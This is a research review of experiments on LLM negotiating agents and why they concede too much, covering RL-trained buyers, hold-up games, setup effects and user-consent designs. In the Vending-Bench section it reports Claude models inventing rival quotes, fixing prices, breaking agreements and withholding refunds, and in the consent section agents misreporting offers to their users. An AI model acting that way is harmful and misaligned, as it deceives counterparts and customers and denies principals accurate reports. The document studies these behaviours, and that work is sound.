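Low agreeableness can also prevent deals. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026), pairs of GPT-4o agents low in agreeableness reached a deal only 1% of the time. In one exchange, the seller's agent asked $50 for an air conditioner's remote control, and the buyer's agent objected that other remotes cost much less. If there were prices that both principals would have accepted in these sales, their agents' firmness left both worse off.

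In *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games*, Noh and Chang (2024) ran 1,500 simulated negotiations between agents with assigned personalities and linked low agreeableness with more "rational" bargaining. They suggest that models may default to fair behavior but can exploit agreeable opponents when prompted to. These results count against the idea that post-training fixes a model at one level of softness. They don't show how soft a model is by default, since that would require comparing these agents with ones that had no assigned personality.

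### Training a buyer on its profit

Liu, Chen and colleagues took Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized model that its developer had already post-trained, and trained it further as a buyer. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The score for a completed purchase was

reward = (budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|

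so the buyer earned 1 if it paid only the seller's cost and 0 if it spent its whole budget. Talks without a deal also scored 0, and an offer above the budget scored −1. When the seller's cost exceeded the budget, any deal would have scored below 0, which taught the buyer to walk away.

The seller ran on the original, untrained model. Software blocked the seller from going below its cost, so the buyer could not profit from that mistake. The two bargained over 802 real products for up to six rounds. Each training step used 512 negotiations, or about 30,000 over 60 steps.

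The buyer started by opening close to its full budget. Within about 12 training steps it had learned to open much lower, and for a while so low that the seller often walked away. It then raised its opening bids and reached more deals. From around step 30 its bids fell again, but about 90% of the talks still succeeded. Liu, Chen and colleagues credit better persuasion, although the buyer may also have learned when this particular seller would give in.

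In one example, a bottle of cologne cost the seller $23.24, and the buyer's budget was $56. Before training, the buyer's agent opened at $50, and when the seller asked for $60, it immediately raised its offer to $56. After training, it offered $10, $25 and then $30, which the seller accepted. The buyer kept 79% of the surplus instead of nothing.

The table shows results for 128 products that the researchers had left out of the training. The share of surplus covers only completed deals.

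| Buyer | Average reward | Deals closed | Buyer's share of surplus | Over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained on profit | 0.77 | 92% | 84% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, before that training | 0.01 | 73% | 24% | 10.4% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 0.40 | 92% | 44% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 without reasoning | 0.35 | 84% | 43% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning | 0.32 | 92% | 33% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 without reasoning | 0.26 | 86% | 33% | 1.6% |
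| Qwen3-235B | 0.11 | 79% | 17% | 2.3% |

Most of the trained buyer's gain came from the seller. If every product had the same surplus and failed talks counted as zero, the seller's average share would have fallen from 56% to 15%. The additional deals also created some value for the two sides together.

The improvement carried over to a harder seller. Against GPT-5.4, the trained buyer kept 41% of the surplus, compared with 18% for a GPT-5.4 buyer and 4% for the untrained Qwen3-30B. But it closed only 75% of its deals, compared with 91% for the GPT-5.4 buyer. The study also gives 41% as the trained buyer's average over all talks, which can't be right if the buyer earned nothing in a quarter of them.

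The experiment shows that training can remove much of the softness, but it does not show what caused it. Before training, Qwen3-30B closed only 73% of the possible deals. An agent that gave way to please its counterpart should have closed more, though some of the talks ended because Qwen3-30B made offers above the budget.

### Does begging work?

In a more revealing test from the same study, the researchers instructed some sellers to beg for a better price, others to insult the buyer, and others to refuse almost everything. If models yield out of sympathy, buyers should pay much more when the seller begs.

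| Buyer's average reward | Ordinary seller | Begging | Insulting | Stubborn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained on profit | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.07 | −0.02 |

Liu, Chen and colleagues say that general-purpose models show "artificial empathy" toward begging sellers. But these models had far more trouble with stubborn sellers than with begging ones. Begging lowered GPT-5.4's reward by only 0.02, for example, while stubbornness removed nearly all of it. A begging seller may also have been quicker to lower its own price, which would hide some of the effect of the buyer's sympathy.

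### When reinforcement learning makes agents too eager

Reinforcement learning can also make agents softer. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) first trained a model on examples of bargaining, which made it selective about the deals it accepted. Reinforcement learning then made it more inclined to close deals, and the researchers concluded that the reward needed a better design.

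A badly chosen reward can therefore teach an agent to agree too early, even when nobody has trained it to please the counterpart. If a poor deal earns a small reward and a refusal earns none, accepting the poor deal looks better unless the agent also learns that holding out often brings a better one. The same study compared five leading models and found that opening ambitiously and then making measured concessions worked better than being accommodating.

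### Copying people or lacking skill

Soft bargaining may instead come from the text that base models are trained on, which includes many examples of people haggling. People often settle halfway, so learning from them would explain why agents do too. A tendency to please would not by itself explain why agents stop there. Shapira and colleagues found that base models predict human bargaining better than post-trained models do, which suggests that models learn these patterns before post-training.

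Copying people can't explain everything, though. In the house sale described earlier, human sellers got half the surplus, while sellers running on two small OpenAI models typically got none. If those models had been copying people, they should have gotten about half too.

Lack of skill better explains other failures, such as the supply contracts that lost money because an agent got the arithmetic wrong. More reasoning seems to help with such mistakes. When DeepSeek-V3.1 reasoned first, it stopped going over budget and closed more deals, but its share of the surplus stayed at 33%. GPT-5.4's share hardly changed either. Size didn't help within the Qwen3 family, where the 235-billion-parameter model kept less of the surplus than the untrained 30-billion-parameter one.

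Reasoning made these buyers more careful but not noticeably tougher. Their softness could come from a habit of accommodating others or from too little practice at bargaining. Training on profit would reduce it in either case.

### Helpful models that bargain hard

Andon Labs has also built a simulated vending business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an agent runs the business for a simulated year. The agent sets prices, orders stock and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to take advantage of it. Several Claude models from 2026 have bargained aggressively in this simulation or in its multiplayer version, Vending-Bench Arena.

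According to Inc., Andon Labs says Claude Opus 4.6 made up competing quotes and gave them to a supplier. In the multiplayer version, it also organized a price cartel, proposing $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes similar behavior in June 2026 by Claude Fable 5, which falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price. It was also the only model to start price-fixing when it competed with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

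TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 went further in the simulation. It invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and kept money it owed customers by ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. Its average final balance of $11,182 was a record. By contrast, an earlier Claude model in Project Vend had given customers things for free.

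Anthropic trains all these models to be helpful, so helpfulness training doesn't prevent hard bargaining when profit is the goal. It could still make a model soft by default, and a strong profit goal could override that. The final balance only roughly measures negotiating skill, because it depends on what the agent stocks and charges as well as what it pays suppliers.

The suppliers and customers were simulated, and some models appear to have taken that into account. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs suggests that a model may find it easier to justify unethical actions if it thinks they don't affect real people. A model that lies to a simulated supplier might therefore treat a real one more gently. Claude Opus 4.8 mostly avoided unethical tactics, sometimes because it suspected that the simulation would punish them. It declined to fix prices with a competitor on the grounds that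 this was risky and "probably against the rules".

Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessor but earned less, and someone ranking models by profit alone could mistake its lower profit for a sign of soft bargaining. An agent that refuses to invent a rival quote may pay more for its stock, and one that refuses to fix prices may have to charge less. Many principals would accept those losses, because lying to suppliers could damage their reputation and price-fixing could lead to legal action against them.

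## How much comes from the way the negotiation is set up?

Some setups produce quick deals or even splits regardless of the model's disposition. For instance, if one side names a single price and the other gets nothing by refusing, the second side should accept almost anything. New models from Anthropic and OpenAI did so in a recent experiment, and changing one term of the contract raised the price from almost nothing to $15,000. But the setup can't explain everything, because when Qian and colleagues had people and language models play the same trading game, the models made more generous offers than the people did.

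### Accepting almost nothing

*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies a seller who can adapt a product for one buyer at a cost of $8,000. The adaptation raises the product's value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000, and nobody else wants the product. Once the seller has paid for the adaptation, the buyer can offer only $1,000. The seller loses $7,000 by accepting and $8,000 by refusing, so it accepts. A seller who expects this doesn't adapt the product, and the two sides miss out on $4,000 of surplus. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

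Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol played these games with instructions to maximize their own side's profit. The last column of the table gives human results from an earlier laboratory experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz.

| Contract | Price between agents | Agents that adapted | People who adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: the buyer makes one offer | Almost always $0 or $1,000 | 0% | 41.5% |
| Fixed price of $15,000 | No sale, because buyers refused to sign | 0% | 23.4% |
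| Buyer may buy at $15,000 or not at all | $15,000 | 100% | 90.9% |
| Buyer may buy at $15,000 or make another offer | Almost always $0 or $1,000 | 0% | 67.2% |

In half of the games, all the values were three times as large, but buyers still offered $0 or $1,000. Only two offers in 864 games exceeded $1,000, and sellers accepted every offer.

These sellers could not have done better by refusing, so taking the first offer and keeping at most a tenth of the surplus is not evidence that they were soft. When Yao and colleagues removed the instruction to maximize profit, the sellers' decisions to adapt stayed the same and buyers still offered almost nothing. So these two models seem to bargain hard even without being told to be selfish. But the game stated all the values and allowed only one offer, so it tested whether the models could work out the right move, not whether they would hold firm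 in a long conversation.

Smaller models did show softness in a related game. The buyer chose how much to invest and then named a price, and the seller was a program that accepted any offer of $500 or more. Opus and Sol always offered $500. GPT-5.6 Luna lost an average of $88,900 out of a possible $137,000, mostly by offering far more than it needed to. When the prompt explained how the program would respond, Luna's average loss fell to $37,200 and Claude Haiku 5.5's fell from $31,800 to $5,100. Much of this overpayment therefore came from a lack of skill in working out what the seller would accept.

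### When refusing brings nothing

Many experiments score a failed negotiation as zero and tell the agent nothing about other buyers or sellers. This gives any agent a reason to settle early. Suppose the seller of the folding bike has an offer that would bring a gain of $15. The next offer would bring $20, but there is a one-in-four chance that the buyer leaves first. Waiting is worth

0.75 × $20 = $15

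so the seller might as well accept now. If a second buyer stands ready with an offer that would bring $10, waiting is worth

0.75 × $20 + 0.25 × $10 = $17.50

and accepting now is premature.

A stated alternative may not help an agent that doesn't know how to use it. In Shah and colleagues' house sales, o4-mini agreed on the highest price the buyer could accept even when the buyer had good alternatives and was in no hurry.

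A limit on the number of turns adds further pressure. If neither agent loses anything by waiting until the limit, the one that makes the last offer can demand nearly everything, as the buyers did in the hold-up game. The other agent should accept any earlier offer that leaves it something. Limits have ranged from six rounds in GPT-5's negotiations with students to 30 in Zhu, Sun and colleagues' consumer sales. Those studies also differed in their models, goods and prompts, so we can't isolate the limit's effect by comparing them.

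Some prompts specify when the agent should accept an offer. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), agents negotiate with counterparts such as landlords, insurers and refund desks for at most ten turns. The principal's instructions include both a reservation value and an auto-accept threshold. An agent that accepts the first offer that reaches the threshold may be doing what its principal asked, even if the counterpart would have offered more.

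### Symmetry and copies of the same model

Theory predicts an even split when two equally patient sides know each other's reservation values and neither has a better position. Many experiments come close to these conditions by accident. If the prompt gives a price range whose ends are the two sides' reservation values, the middle is an obvious place to settle.

But disclosure alone doesn't make agents meet in the middle. Both sides in the hold-up game knew all the values, yet the buyer took nearly everything because only the buyer could name a price. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) studied agents that shared resources but needed different amounts for their projects. The two agents asked for equal quantities in only 12.5% of rounds, and about half of those rounds had a worse joint outcome than was possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made equal requests most often, at 15.9%, and GPT-5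 Mini least often, at 10.7%. These models therefore used an equal split only as an occasional shortcut, but measuring how much symmetry encourages equal splits would require a version where the agents have equal needs.

Using one model as both buyer and seller creates a different problem. Its average share across the two roles is half of the surplus the copies realize, however soft or hard it is. Softness can then show up only in differences between the roles, in the timing of concessions or in lost joint gains. Copies may also share habits that make agreement easier, and Oh and colleagues found that agents from the same model family usually agreed more often.

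In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues varied the agents' capability in more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. More capable agents created more joint value but also took more from weaker counterparts. An experiment in which a model negotiates only with copies of itself can't detect the second effect. In the hold-up study, by contrast, the results were the same whether Opus sold to Sol, Sol sold to Opus, or Sol sold to itself.

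### The counterpart in the user's place

Chat models receive text labeled as standing instructions, the user's messages or the model's own replies. There is often no separate label for the other negotiator's messages. In the sample code that Albayaydh and Zhao published, each agent receives the other's messages as if they came from its user. A model trained to help its user might then concede to the other negotiator.

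To test directly whether agents bargain softly because they mistake the counterpart for their user, one could send the same counterpart messages under different labels and compare the prices. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a less direct test. They gave some agents a private channel to a simulated user who answered every question with a neutral phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". These agents earned about the same as agents without a user. If this confusion were the main cause of soft bargaining, the presence of a separate user should have helped them earn more. But adding the user didn't necessarily change the label on the counterpart's messages, so the question remains open.

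### Fixed formats for offers

Albayaydh and Zhao tested whether stricter rules lead to better deals. Two agents divided 100 units each of two goods, A and B. One agent valued each unit of A at 2 and each unit of B at 1, and the other agent's values were the reverse. Giving each agent all of its preferred good creates a total value of 400, while an even split of both goods creates 300, or 75% as much.

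In one version, the agents talked freely. In another, they had to send their offers and acceptances in a fixed format. In a third, software also checked each message and sent it back if it broke the rules. Each row of the table covers 30 negotiations, and the last two columns cover completed deals only.

| Model | Messages | Deals | Average share of maximum value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
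| Llama 3.1 8B | Free | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format, checked | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed format | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed format, checked | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

The rise in the deal rate is smaller than it looks. When Albayaydh and Zhao read the three negotiations recorded as failures in the first row, they found that two were agreements their software had missed. In one, the agent had written "ACCEPT" on the same line as the terms instead of on its own line. The true deal rate for that row was therefore about 97%.

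In free conversation, both models created almost exactly as much value as an even split would have. The prompt's instruction to find a division "you both find acceptable" may have encouraged this. The fixed format clearly helped Llama 4 Scout find trades across issues, but not the smaller model. Checking the messages made results more consistent without raising the average much. These figures measure only combined value, so they can't show whether the rules kept one agent from being soft.

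Some rules make an agent's bargaining skill matter less. Albayaydh and Zhao also ran an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The item was worth 90 to one agent and 65 to the next. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 every time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so once in 30 auctions and otherwise bid between 75 and 100. This difference, which Albayaydh and Zhao consider their most striking result, didn't change what the winner paid, because any bid above the second-highest wins at the same price. A seller with several interested buyers could use such an auction to avoid haggling.

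### Instructions written by the principals

The instructions in the prompt are also part of the setup. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for agents negotiating the sale of a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal created $4,000 of surplus for them to split. Each participant wrote instructions for both roles and could test them in unlimited simulations before submitting them. Participants earned a $1 bonus for every $1,000 of surplus their agent captured, averaged over the two roles. An agent that settled on $20,000 every time would have earned its author $2.

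In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), AI agents negotiated the price of a car on behalf of participants. The outcomes clustered around an even split and around zero, which is what both sides got when talks failed. The even splits are hard to interpret as softness, because the even-split price of $20,000 was also the middle of the car's published price range. The instructions that participants wrote for their agents made a large difference. Participants' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation in outcomes, while embeddings, which represent the text of the prompts as lists of numbers, explained 63%. The researchers call the ability to write good instructions "machine fluency". Results varied at least as much between agents as between people who negotiated for themselves.

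This seems to contradict Anthropic's finding that instructions had little effect in Project Deal and Project Swap. Part of the reason may be that Anthropic compared broad styles, such as ruthless and considerate, while an embedding reflects the whole prompt, which can include an opening price, a plan for concessions and a point at which to walk away. But an embedding is a long list of numbers, which can also fit chance differences, so the 63% would be more convincing if it came from predictions about prompts that the researchers hadn't used in the fit.

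Project Deal also asked less of its participants, who only had to answer Anthropic's interview questions, whereas Imas and colleagues asked theirs for a strategy and paid them according to how well it worked.

The two projects' findings also differ on how much the model matters. Imas and colleagues report that better models made little difference, while Anthropic found that Opus clearly outperformed Haiku. A detailed playbook may leave less for the model to work out. If so, the choice of model would matter most when the instructions are brief.

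### Letting a program choose the offers

If an agent is soft because it picks poor numbers, a separate program can pick them instead. *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs* (Xia, He and colleagues, 2024) suggests this for the buyer, with the program computing the offers and the language model putting them into words. This also helps test the cause of the softness. If the principal's result improves when the program takes over, the problem came at least partly from the model's choice of offers, not only from how it talked.

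The scripted offers in Oh and colleagues' later tests worked this way, and they got the buyers better prices but fewer deals. With their own offers, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained about $23, $14 and $6 per completed deal (average gain divided by deal rate), compared with about $50, $52 and $61 with the script. The script may have raised these gains partly by losing deals that had little surplus to begin with. Even so, it made the three buyers much more alike on price, though not in how many deals they closed.

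So Claude's low gains came largely from the offers it chose. The large differences in deal rates suggest that wording, or knowing when to accept, also mattered. A script that responds to the seller might lose fewer deals than one that follows a fixed schedule.

Software that helps a model plan but doesn't choose its numbers has made no clear difference. This was true of the scaffolding GPT-5 used when it negotiated against students, and of Cosentino and colleagues' template for reciprocal trades.

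### Enforcing price limits

An agent can exceed a limit that is set only in its prompt. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone but whose agent agreed to pay $900. Software that rejects any purchase above $500 would have prevented this.

Blocking purchases that exceed the budget lowers the deal rate by removing deals the principal never wanted. In Zhu, Sun and colleagues' study of consumer sales, Qwen2.5-7B overspent in 11.76% of negotiations, so a block would have prevented a purchase in at most that share of them, and in fewer if the agents then agreed on a price within budget. A block doesn't help when an agent stays within its budget but pays more than it has to.

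A stricter limit can improve the price, provided the counterpart knows about it and believes it. In the table, a seller needs at least $40 for a bike and meets buyers whose highest prices are equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. In the first row, the agents always split the surplus evenly. In the second, software rejects any price below $70, and every buyer willing to pay $70 does so.

| Rule | Sales | Average price | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain |
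|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the surplus evenly | 60% | $55 | $9 | $9.00 |
| Reject anything below $70 | 30% | $70 | $9 | $4.50 |

The stricter limit raises the price by $15 and halves the number of sales, which leaves the seller no better off and the buyers worse off. The same limit would help a seller whose agent usually gets less than half of the surplus and hurt one whose agent already gets more than half.

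### Checking back with the principal

Pan and colleagues ran 11,200 negotiations to see what happens when the principal stays involved. They used seven bargaining games and eight models, with the same model on both sides. In some runs, one agent could consult a simulated user during the talks and needed that user's consent to close a deal. The table shows the average change in payout for the side with the user, and how often its agent misled or wrongly pressured that user.

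| User's involvement | Change in payout | Agent misled or pressured its user |
|---|---|---|
| None, only written preferences | baseline | not applicable |
| Neutral replies only | −0.3% | 8.6% |
| Guidance before the talks, then neutral replies | +7.0% | 8.8% |
| Full involvement | +13.7% | 14.3% |

With a fully involved user, agents made an average of 5.0 offers instead of 2.9 and conceded in smaller steps. Their payouts rose most in the games where there was only money to divide, by 35.8% when negotiating the price of a single good and 25.9% when splitting $100. If every $100 game ended in a deal, the side with the user would get about $63 instead of $50. Payouts didn't detectably change in the two games where agents divided several kinds of items.

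A failed negotiation paid nothing, so these payouts combine the effects on price and on the deal rate. Any extra deals could explain all of the gain in the $100 game only if many negotiations without a user had failed.

The user ran on GPT-5.6 Terra, so weaker agents were getting advice from a stronger model. But GPT-5.6 Terra agents also gained 9.6% from having a user, so better advice isn't the whole explanation. An agent may be less likely to settle early when somebody reminds it what its principal wants.

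The consent step is weak because the user sees only what the agent reports. In one negotiation, an agent urged its user to accept a deal by claiming that the seller would not lower the price, although the seller had never said so. Claude Haiku 4.5 misreported something to its user in 46% of negotiations and GPT-5.6 Terra in 1.3%. A user who approves a deal because of a false report has unknowingly agreed too early, so the approval screen should show the counterpart's actual offers.

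Principals could also do more of the negotiating themselves. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compares delegating to an AI with two other arrangements: the AI suggests proposals and the person decides, or the person drafts proposals and the AI comments on them.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

None of these results separates the setup from the effects of training, because no study changed both at once. A better experiment would take three versions of one model: the base model, the version its developer post-trained to be helpful, and a version further trained on negotiated profit. Liu, Chen and colleagues have already produced the third kind from Qwen3-30B. Each version would bargain under every combination of these settings:

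- the counterpart's messages arrive under the user's label or as part of a labeled transcript
- the agent has no outside option or a stated one
- the talks last at most six turns or at most 30
- the counterpart's reservation value is private or disclosed
- the agent chooses its own offers or a program computes them.

That makes 32 setups for each version, or 96 combinations. Running 100 negotiations for each combination would bring the total to 9,600, fewer than Pan and colleagues ran. If the agent's share of the surplus typically varies by 30 percentage points between negotiations, the estimated effect of a single setting on one version would be accurate to within about 2 points.

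The counterpart should be a program with fixed rules, so that the model's share isn't half by construction. The researchers should assign all reservation values, include some cases with no bargaining zone, and compute the best possible strategy for each setup. They should then compare both the prices and how far each agent falls short of that strategy, because even a sensible agent settles for less when it has no outside option, and would look soft if judged on price alone.

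The possible causes predict different results:

| Main cause | Base and post-trained versions | What reduces the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness training | Post-trained version yields more | Moving the counterpart's messages out of the user's label |
| Lack of skill | Both do badly | Computed offers |
| Setup | Both do about equally well | Little, because both were already close to the best strategy |

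Base models have not learned to follow chat instructions, so all three versions should see the same worked examples. The base model can receive the labels as plain text, where they should have little effect.

The profit-trained version would show how much softness training can remove, but not why the model was soft, because training for profit both improves skill and rewards holding out. A fourth version could help separate these explanations by practicing on the same negotiations with a reward based only on how accurately it estimates the counterpart's reservation value. If it bargained almost as well as the profit-trained version, the original model mostly lacked skill. If it estimated that value correctly and still gave the surplus away, the cause was a habit of yielding.
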